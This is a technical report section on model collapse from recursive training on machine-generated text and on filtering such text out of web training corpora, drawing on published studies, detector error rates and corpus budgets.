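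Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every round. But in almost every run, the variance still shrinks towards zero. The random changes multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the variance. After 100 rounds, half of all runs have less than about 36% of the original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with this corrected formula and a fixed sample size, the variance tends to zero with probability 1.

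### Keeping the original data

Suppose instead that we keep the 100 original values, add 100 new ones from the latest curve each round, and fit the next curve to all of them. In round k the new values are 1/k of the data, so their narrower spread matters less. Their mean also differs slightly from the mean of the older values, which adds some spread back. The expected loss of variance in round k is 1/(n × k²), or 1%, 0.25% and 0.11% in the first three rounds. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the total loss levels off at about 1.6%.

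| What each new curve learns from | Expected variance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest 100 values | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Only the latest curve's output, with 100 more values each round | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| The original values and all later ones | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Adding 100 more values each round only slows the decline, but faster growth can stop it. If the number of values doubled every round, the losses would be 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, or about 2% in total. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how fast the sample has to grow and finds that it must grow faster when the estimates are biased. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in the set.

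Even when the program keeps all the data, it gains no information about the original curve after the first round. After 100 rounds it has 10,000 values, but only the first 100 came from that curve. If all 10,000 had come from it, the program's estimate of the mean would be about 13 times as accurate.

### What researchers found in 2024

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on these continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. After several generations without any original text, it was 20 to 28 points higher.

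The text also became incoherent. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the damage was minor when the researchers included a random tenth of the original text in every generation's training data. Their way of generating text made collapse more likely, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so dropped rare wording from the next model's training data.

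Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The researchers trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on a set of simple children's stories, then had each model generate a new set of the same size. When each new set replaced the last one, the error on unseen stories rose. When the sets accumulated, the error stayed level or fell for every size of model. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data here were machine-generated.)

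They also proved for linear regression what the table above shows for a bell curve. If each round's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the all-machine dataset grows steadily, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and if data accumulate, it stays below a fixed limit. In their image experiment, however, a generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

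Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier result without any repeated training. In their model, a linear rule turns each input into an answer, and machine-generated examples follow a slightly different rule from human ones. With unlimited data, the fitted rule is the average of the two, weighted by their shares. If p is the machine-generated share and G is the average squared difference between the answers that the two rules give, the error that remains is

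error floor = p² × G

More data can't lower this floor, so even a 1% share eventually stops further gains. But the floor is only a ten-thousandth of G at 1%, compared with about 6% of G at 24%. If the noise in the answers has a variance of G, ordinary error from limited data falls to the floor at about 10,000 examples per parameter for a 1% share and about 17 for a 24% share. These figures are for a regression, so they don't carry over to language models, but they show how much the effects of 1% and 24% can differ under the same theorem.

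Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models are generally harmed more when the two rules differ a lot, but this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

| | Shumailov and colleagues | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues | A web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | Discarded, or a tenth kept | All kept | Only one round | Old crawls remain available, though pages disappear from new ones |
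| New human data | None | None | A fixed share of the total | People keep adding pages |
| Source of machine data | The previous model | All earlier models in one chain | Any source that differs from the human data | Models from many companies, old and new |
| Selection of the output | None by people | None by people | None | Publishers choose and edit text, and corpus builders filter it |

Accumulation most closely matches a developer who adds new crawls to old ones, but it includes no new human text, so it is more pessimistic than the real web. A developer who uses only the newest crawl replaces some old data but still gets new human writing. Dohmatob's theory fits the web in one respect, because chatbots differ from people in consistent ways, such as word choice, and those differences don't average out as random errors do.

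The researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, it means that the error grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues use the term when more data no longer improves the model. The bell curve that keeps its original values collapses in the second sense but not in the first, so "accumulation prevents collapse" and "a small machine share causes collapse" can both be true.

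### When nobody knows which examples are human

Web pages don't come with reliable labels of who wrote them. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analyse a learner that also lacks such labels. Its first batch of data is all human-generated. In every later batch, a share α comes from its own previous model, and it can't tell which examples these are.

They start with a learner that estimates a mean by averaging everything it has ever received, with equal weight. Let V be the variance of its error, as a multiple of the variance after the first batch. In round t,

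V(t) = [(t − 1 + α) ÷ t]² × V(t − 1) + 1/t²

Starting from V(1) = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Machine share of later batches | V after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.056 |
| 75% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.63 |

At a machine share of 25%, learning continues but is about half as efficient as with human data alone. If the learner could identify and leave out the machine-generated quarter, V would be 0.013. Above 50%, the error shrinks much more slowly. At 75%, halving V takes about four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. At 100%, V approaches π²/6, as it does for the bell curve, and the learner would do better to ignore everything after the first batch.

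Amin and colleagues prove that when the share of machine-generated text is high enough, giving more weight to the first batch works better than weighting all batches equally, even if later batches still contain some human data. For a web corpus, this would mean giving more weight to pages from before 2022, but the facts on those pages are older.

With yes-or-no answers, treating all examples alike can prevent learning altogether. Suppose a question comes up once in n examples, on average. A first batch of n examples omits it about 37% of the time, in which case the learner has to guess and may be wrong. In later batches, the learner itself produces a share α of the answers to that question. If α is more than half, the wrong answers can outnumber the right ones forever, and the learner, which follows the majority, then never corrects its mistake. After a wrong guess, the chance that wrong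 answers hold the majority from the question's first appearance onwards is 2α − 1, or 50% when α is 75%.

Even if programs wrote only a quarter of the pages in a corpus, they may have written well over half of the pages on a subject that few people write about.

Amin and colleagues give two methods that keep learning as long as some of the data comes from humans. In the first, the learner occasionally releases a model that answers at random. That model's answers add noise to later training data but no consistent error, so the learner still finds the right answer in the long run. The second method compares each example with the previous model's answer. If the two differ, the example must come from a human, because a machine-generated one would match. This method learns faster but requires knowing what share of the data is machine-generated.

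Neither method is practical for a web corpus. A company would have to release a useless model on purpose, or know exactly what every other company's chatbot would have written. Web text also has no single right answer to compare against. The results do show that models in this setting collapse because training treats all examples alike, and that contamination alone doesn't make learning impossible.

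### Models that learn from each other

Most theory of model collapse considers one model trained on its own output, but a web crawl contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw the models as points, with an arrow from one to another if the second trains on the first's output. Human data are another point, with only outgoing arrows. A model that no longer changes also counts as a stable source.

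Whether a model collapses depends on which models and data sources it learns from, directly or indirectly. If every model it learns from has a path back to a stable source, its error stays under control however many rounds of training follow. But direct access to a stable source isn't enough. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on itself. The second model collapses, which causes the first to collapse too.

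Developers of large models train on human text, directly or through another model's output, so by this result the web as a whole should not collapse. The proof assumes that all the models are meant to learn the same thing and are trained in regular rounds. These assumptions are only roughly true of chatbots.

Tests with language models are still small. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) predicts that the damage nearly levels off if every generation's training data includes some human text, and keeps growing if it includes none. It tests this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters over seven generations, with machine-generated text making up from 0% to 100% of the training data. The 0% chain is a control, because repeated fine-tuning could change a model's performance even without machine text. It is not yet known whether larger models show the same patterns.

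### Machine text that developers choose

Developers often deliberately train models on machine-generated text, which they call synthetic data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on it for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers used the language model Mistral 7B to generate two main kinds of text. The first was pages from Common Crawl, rephrased either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters, based on keywords or outlines taken from Common Crawl.

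They then compared models trained on this text with models trained on ordinary crawl text. The measure was how well each model predicted 14 other kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. These are the results as the amount of training text increased:

| Training text | Result compared with crawl text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No clear advantage |
| One-third rephrased | Better, reaching the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
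| Two-thirds rephrased | Better, by about as much |
| All textbooks | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Worse at first, better after about 20 billion tokens |

Mixing rephrased text with natural text did no harm in these tests. The best share of rephrased text seemed to be about 30%, although the finer search included no shares between 20% and 50%. For generated textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in smaller runs. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion model was no more useful than text from the 8-billion one.

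The comparison favours rephrasing somewhat because the crawl text was unfiltered. A model that rewrites a messy page in clear English also cleans it, so the gain over a well-filtered corpus may be smaller.

A formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that, with unlimited data and model size, crawl text alone would have the highest loss of all the mixtures. This need not contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem that any fixed share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error, because they define synthetic data as any data that differ from the text used for testing. Unfiltered crawl text differs from Wikipedia articles too, so the theorem doesn't determine whether crawl text alone or a mixture with synthetic data would do better. Kang and colleagues' prediction goes far beyond the sizes they tested, and they trained only one generation of models.

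### Why text in a crawl is different

A developer who generates training text chooses the topics, how much of the text to use and which outputs to discard. If the result is bad, the developer can remove the text and try again. In a web crawl, machine-generated pages come unlabelled and in whatever amount publishers have produced. Publishers choose subjects that attract search traffic, so they may add hundreds more guides to a topic the corpus already covers well.

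Both kinds of text that Kang and colleagues tested have rough equivalents on the web. When someone pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks for better English, the chatbot rephrases facts that came from a person. Someone who gives a chatbot a search keyword and publishes the resulting article is doing nearly what the researchers did to make textbooks. The experiments therefore suggest that edited pages are less of a concern, and that the harm from wholly generated articles depends on their share of the training data. Even the generated textbooks were useful when they made up one-third of a large enough dataset, but the researchers had prompted for accuracy and variety, which a spammer may not do.

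### Rare content, style and test scores

Machine-generated text can change a model in several ways, and each needs its own test. The shrinking bell curve illustrates one of them, the loss of rare content. If one page in 1,000 in a text collection mentions a certain plant, and a model generates 1,000 new pages at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the new pages mentions it. If those pages then replace the old ones, mentions of the plant disappear from the collection permanently. If they are added to the old ones, the mentions survive but may make up a smaller share of the collection. The model's average performance can still look good, because the plant seldom comes up. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups.

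A model can acquire another model's style in a single round of training, without losing knowledge. If a quarter of the training text comes from chatbots that use a word five times as often as people do, the word will be twice as common in that text as in human writing. A model that predicts the text well will use the word at this higher rate, at least until further training changes its style.

Models can also pick up less visible traits from generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. Another copy of the original model also came to prefer owls after training on that data. The effect didn't occur when the two models had different origins, so a crawl full of other companies' chatbot text may be less likely to cause it.

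Accuracy on standard tests is the most common measure, but it is probably the last to show a loss of rare content, because the questions are mostly about topics that many pages cover. Xie and Hu recommend also tracking how varied a model's wording is and how well it handles rare names and subjects.

Their review also suggests limits on the synthetic share: 60% to 90% for creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. It cites no experiment for these numbers, but *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) supports the general idea of a limit. According to its theory, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, and the amount of synthetic data in a mixture must be chosen carefully.

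### Evidence from real crawls

Experiments with real crawl pages come closer to a corpus builder's situation. In 2024, *FineWeb* described how Hugging Face built a training set from 96 crawls. To compare the crawls, the company's researchers trained two models on each, with 1.8 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens per model. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The last few crawls produced strong models.

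The researchers wondered whether text from ChatGPT had improved the results, so they counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The counts were roughly constant until a crawl from early 2023, then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that the extra machine-generated text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

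This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. The method could detect large effects, since Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used similar models to show a clear benefit from better text extraction. But machine text probably made up less than a tenth of pages at that time, based on growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues. Unexplained differences between crawls could also have hidden a small effect in either direction. The tests were questions on subjects such as common sense and school science, chosen because small models could make steady progress on them. A loss of rare facts or a change in style would hardly affect the scores.

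Researchers have since trained models on newer pages. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used three training sets made from Common Crawl, one of which, FineWeb-Edu, runs from 2013 to 2025. For each year of each set they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters, then tested it on text from every other year. To allow for some years being harder to predict, they calculated

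excess loss = loss of the model from another year − loss of the model from the test year

The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew with the gap between them. It was larger when an older model predicted newer text than when a newer model predicted older text. A detector's scores and the frequency of four chatbot phrases were flat before ChatGPT and rose sharply afterwards in the two sets that cover those years.

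Thomas and colleagues conclude that machine-generated text can't fully explain why recent web text has become harder to predict, though it may have sped up the trend recently. The web was already changing in 2013, with documents getting longer and their subjects and grammar shifting. Subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded the range of sites it visited.

Excess loss also can't show whether a year's text has become worse training material, because it compares each model with one trained on text from the test year. If the text of 2025 were full of repetitive chatbot prose, a model trained on it would predict similar text very well, and its excess loss on 2025 text would be zero by definition.

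Neither study changed the share of machine text while keeping everything else the same. Myakala and colleagues did contaminate training data deliberately and found no loss of accuracy. A clearer test would train several models on the same human pages, mixed with different shares of machine-generated pages from a real crawl, and give every model the same total amount of text. Researchers would then test the models on human writing they had not seen, ask them about rare facts, and count the marker words in their output.

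## Filtering machine-generated text out of a training corpus

Every large web corpus already goes through filters that delete most of the raw crawl, and developers designed some of these filters to catch machine-generated spam. The filters work well on the spam of the 2010s but badly on text from chatbots, so a corpus builder who sees the share of machine text rising cannot rely on them to remove it.

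### What ordinary filters catch

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe a typical set of rules. They built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl to train the Falcon family of models, which Binoculars later used for its scores. A significant fraction of the pages they found were machine-generated spam, mostly keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters. Their filters drop a page if:

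- its site is on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, or its address contains too many suspicious words
- a language classifier can't confidently identify it as English
- too many of its lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat
- it is unusually short or long, or has too many symbols for its number of words
- more than 5% of it consists of social media counters, navigation buttons and similar lines
- it closely matches another page

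About 48% of pages remained after the language step, 23% after the rules on the text itself, and a little over 10% after deduplication.

A page that repeats "cheap plumber Leeds, best plumber Leeds, emergency plumber Leeds" fails the repetition rule. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a related rule that the page would also fail, which requires at least two uses of common words such as "the", "of" and "with". A chatbot's guide to choosing a plumber in Leeds passes both rules, and it has complete sentences, a normal length and few symbols.

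Deduplication doesn't help much with removing machine-generated text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-token sequences. Two articles that a chatbot writes on the same subject will rarely come close to that much overlap.

The contrast also appears in tests of tools that people use to sabotage AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a reproduction of the FineWeb filters kept only 3.0% of the pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages. But a reproduced code filter kept 93.6% of the code from another sabotage tool, although about two-thirds of the samples checked in an audit had defects.

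### What the makers of open corpora do

Developers who have recently published their methods mostly describe filters that do not test whether a machine wrote the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), about a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from 252.6 billion documents in 104 crawls. It describes rules on web addresses, language and the number of sentences, none of which tests who wrote the text. The web pipeline in *K2-V2* (2025) extracts the text, filters it by language, address and quality, and removes personal information and duplicates. It has no step for machine-generated text.

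One of the K2-V2 training sets also passes through a filter that scores the layout of a page, including its headings, lists and tables. Articles written by chatbots usually have many of these, so such a filter could even raise the share of machine-generated text.

The crawls behind *Olmo 3* run from mid-2013 to late 2024, so most predate ChatGPT. The growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in January 2025, less than half the share in August 2026. Developers who run the newest crawls through the same filters will take in much more of such text.

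Other developers add machine text on purpose. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus that includes about 9.3 billion generated tokens, added to cover subjects where web text is scarce or poor. The developers chose the source texts and checked the output, so this example gives little support for keeping unchecked machine text from a crawl.

### Old crawls, whole sites or a different way of training

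Using only crawls from before 2022 is the surest way to avoid chatbot text, and it needs no detector. Mohri and colleagues use a collection of Common Crawl's pages from before 2023 that has 240 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. But strict quality filtering reduces it to about 3.8 trillion, and a model trained on it would have no information about later events. The old pages also include machine translations. These drawbacks matter less to a linguist who wants a record of human writing than to a company building a chatbot.

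Dropping whole sites is practical even in a very large corpus. *Apertus* (2025) did this for sites that block AI crawlers, removing their pages from every crawl back to 2013. Removing older pages makes sense when an owner has opted out, but it would be a mistake when filtering machine text, because many machine-dominated sites have addresses that once belonged to human writers. For those sites, a corpus builder should remove only the pages from after the change. Dropping sites still leaves machine-generated pages on sites that are mostly human-written.

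A developer can also leave the pages in and change how the model learns from them. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a model gives unusually high probabilities to text it generated itself. Their training method therefore ignores every token whose predicted probability is already above a limit, such as 0.9. They tested it on models trained repeatedly on a growing amount of their own output, with some new human text each time. With the method, the models could be trained on 2.3 times as much machine text before their performance declined.

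Those tests used small Llama and Gemma models. The method may also work less well on a web crawl, where most machine text comes from other companies' models. The original Llama model was no more confident about text generated by a fine-tuned version of itself than about unseen text, so the signal may disappear when a different model generated the text.

### Resampling with detector scores

Instead of deleting every flagged page, a builder can make suspicious pages less likely to enter the training set. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on data where the training program didn't know which documents were human. Their detector gives each document a probability q of being machine-generated. The chance of drawing a document is proportional to

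weight = (1 − q)^b

where b corrects for the detector's tendency to call too many texts machine-generated. They calculate b from t, the threshold at which the detector classified best:

b = 1 + t ÷ (1 − t)

Their threshold was 0.867, so b is about 7.5. They then draw 1.5 times as many documents as the pool contains, drawing any one document at most 10 times.

This sampling removes almost all human documents with middling scores from the training set. A document with a q of 0.5 is about 80 times less likely to be drawn than one with a q of 0.1, although the detector would classify both as human at its own threshold.

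Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. Each model wrote continuations of passages from the articles, and these continuations went into the training data for the next generation. Every generation started from the original pretrained model. The table gives the models' perplexity on real articles (lower is better) when the training pool was one-third human text, one-third text from the latest model and one-third text from earlier generations.

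| Model and how it picked words | At the start | After nine generations, all data | After nine generations, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top 50 words only | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, full vocabulary | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top 50 words only | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, slightly favouring probable words | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Resampling prevented 56% to 90% of the rise in perplexity. It also beat training on all the data in the other two mixtures Drayson and colleagues tried. When half the pool was human-written, the resampled data gave better results than the human documents alone. The researchers take this as evidence that well-chosen machine text is useful. But the resampled sets were larger, so the models also trained for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

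The task was easier than filtering a crawl. The machine text came from models with 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the detector was trained on the output of 27 other models. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on unfamiliar kinds of text with GPT-4 as the generator. The researchers only fine-tuned existing models, so it is unknown whether resampling helps when training a large model from scratch.

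### A budget for one billion pages

A corpus builder can estimate what a filter will remove and what it will miss before deleting anything. Suppose a corpus has one billion pages, 24% of them machine-generated, and the detector has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The filter would remove 174 million of the 240 million machine-generated pages and about 34 million of the 760 million human-written ones.

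The second column repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 5.8%, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for .gov pages.

| | 24% machine text | 5.8% machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pages removed | 174 million | 42 million |
| Human pages removed | 34 million | 42 million |
| Human share of removed pages | 16% | 50% |
| Machine pages left | 66 million | 16 million |
| Machine share of what remains | 8.3% | 1.7% |

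The filter deletes one human page for every five machine pages in the first corpus, and one for every machine page in the second. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how valuable the human pages are, and a corpus builder might well decide not to filter a collection of government pages.

The error rates are illustrative and taken from other data. The sensitivity comes from benchmark texts that a model wrote entirely, while the prevalence figures also count edited pages, which a detector may find more or less easily. The false-positive rate comes from old English-only pages of all kinds. On old .gov pages it was 3.4%, and using that rate would lower the human share of the removed pages in the second column from 50% to 43%.

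A more accurate detector would delete far fewer human pages, but it would be expensive to run. If the commercial Pangram 4 wrongly flagged two pages in 20,000, as it did on old crawls, it would delete only about 76,000 of the 760 million human pages. At the 7.6 cents a page that He and Govindan paid for an earlier test, scoring a billion pages would cost $76 million. Using it only to confirm the 208 million pages that the free detector had flagged would still cost about $16 million.

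### Whose writing a filter deletes

A filter based on Open Pangram would treat groups of pages very unequally, because its false-positive rate is 28.5% on pages that combine English with another language. Visokay and colleagues estimate that such bilingual pages make up 25.0% of the eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl, with a machine share of 20.2%. English-only pages make up 35.9%, with a machine share of 32.8%. In a billion pages with that mix, the same filter would have these effects:

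| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 359 million | 250 million |
| Machine pages removed | 85 million | 37 million |
| Human pages removed | 11 million | 57 million |

The filter would delete more human pages than machine ones from the bilingual group. Together, the two groups make up only about three-fifths of the corpus but would lose 68 million human pages, twice the loss in the first budget. False positives also cluster within sites, so some sites could lose nearly all their pages while others lose none.

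Researchers have worried most about people who write in a second language, since some detectors flagged at least half of their essays as machine-generated in 2023. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), those detectors flagged far fewer of the essays after ChatGPT edited the word choices to sound more like a native speaker's. A corpus filter based on those detectors would have deleted many of the original essays and kept the versions ChatGPT had edited.

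Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. They had 135,389 manuscripts from 2018 to 2025, each with a version corrected by a professional native-speaking editor. The data came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. These are the false-positive rates of four detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

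| Detector | Original manuscripts | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Four simpler detectors flagged almost every manuscript, which reflects their default thresholds more than the writers. Editing made MAGE less likely to flag a text but Fast-DetectGPT more likely, so there is no general rule that non-native English looks machine-written. (Another table in the paper puts the fall for MAGE at 13 points instead of 9.) The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show how much of each rate comes from the writers' English and how much from academic style.

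The MAGE detector was trained on a dataset also called MAGE, and Drayson and colleagues trained their detector on the same data. Anyone copying their resampling method should therefore first test the detector on old academic text by non-native writers.

Formulaic writing carries a similar risk. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews earlier work in which detectors often flagged the literature reviews in academic papers and misclassified up to 8% of human manuscripts from some kinds of medical informatics journal. A filter with such errors would remove some of the medical and scientific writing that many developers particularly want.

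Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but a filter using this detector would remove only about five more posts per thousand from the forums for autistic people, and a current detector may behave differently. The detector that flagged 93.1% of the manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues appears to be the same one, so the kind of text can matter far more than who wrote it.

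### Does filtering matter for large models?

Mohri and colleagues challenge the whole practice of filtering. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the crawls before 2023 and used them, with and without filters, to train models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They allowed training to repeat the same text many times because they wanted to know how good a model each dataset could produce with unlimited computing power.

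On the smallest sample, the 15-million-parameter model did better on most of the five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens, than on the full text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the full text than on any filtered version, provided that they were trained for long enough. This is probably because filtering leaves less text, so training has to repeat it, and a large model learns more from a new page of poor text than from another pass through a good one.

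The researchers took extra pages, shuffled the words of each one into random order and added them to the sample. This harmed the smallest model but eventually helped the larger ones, perhaps because a shuffled page about France still contains the words "Paris" and "capital".

Larger collections need much more computing power before the unfiltered text wins. For a model with one billion parameters, that took about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens but about 10 passes through the sample of 10 billion. From this trend, the researchers predict that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat a RefinedWeb-style selection at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs so far. With the usual approximation,

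operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

four passes through the whole collection at that budget would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited, which it is for every developer today.

Their results also provide little evidence about the effects of chatbot text. The crawls they used are from before 2023, and they write that it is "unclear" whether more AI-generated content will do harm. A large model can easily tell shuffled words and random strings from normal writing. The researchers expect damage from false statements that look just like good text, and they argue that old crawls contain few of these. Among pages they found related to exam questions in four subjects, those supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. Fluent machine text with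 invented facts could change that ratio.

The measure of success matters too. Mohri and colleagues averaged each model's loss across three collections, one of which, Cosmopedia, is machine-generated. A model that picked up a chatbot's style from its training data could do better on that part of the test. More computing power doesn't help a linguist who wants to study human writing.

To test filtering on a recent crawl, Barbaro and colleagues trained models on three versions of part of FineWeb: the full set, one without the pages that a detector from the company UncovAI had flagged as machine-generated, and one with some of the human pages removed instead. The model trained without the flagged pages did best. A model card from UncovAI, apparently for the same work, describes a model with 135 million parameters and 200,000 pages from a spring 2024 crawl, of which the detector had flagged more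 than 16%. Growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of English-only pages were machine-generated at that time, so some of the deleted pages were probably human. The result is encouraging for filtering, but Mohri and colleagues found that filters help most with models this small.

### What to do after a warning

The cheapest checks should come first, because they may show that no filter is needed.

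1. Keep dated snapshots of the raw pages, and record which version of the detector scored each one.

2. Watch the trend for another crawl or two, both overall and within each language and type of site.

3. Read some of the flagged pages, sorted by site. If a few sites supply most of them, removing those sites from the date when their writing changed may be enough. If most date from before 2022, the detector is at fault.

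4. Run a small training comparison. Hugging Face chose the filters for FineWeb by training models on data with and without each step. For machine text, one model should train on everything, another on the data without the flagged pages, and a third on the data with the same amount of text removed at random. All three should see the same number of tokens and take the same tests, including questions about rare facts. Because small models tend to benefit more from filtering, it is worth repeating the comparison with a larger model to see whether the gain shrinks.

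5. Filter only where the comparison shows a benefit and most flags are correct, and delete no more than the estimated machine share. Myakala and colleagues planted eight facts in a small corpus that was 70% machine text and deleted the most suspicious parts first. The model they trained on the rest remembered the facts just as well after they had deleted 60% of the corpus, but at 75% they were deleting the facts themselves. The removed pages and their scores should go into storage, so that a builder with a better detector can put the human ones back.
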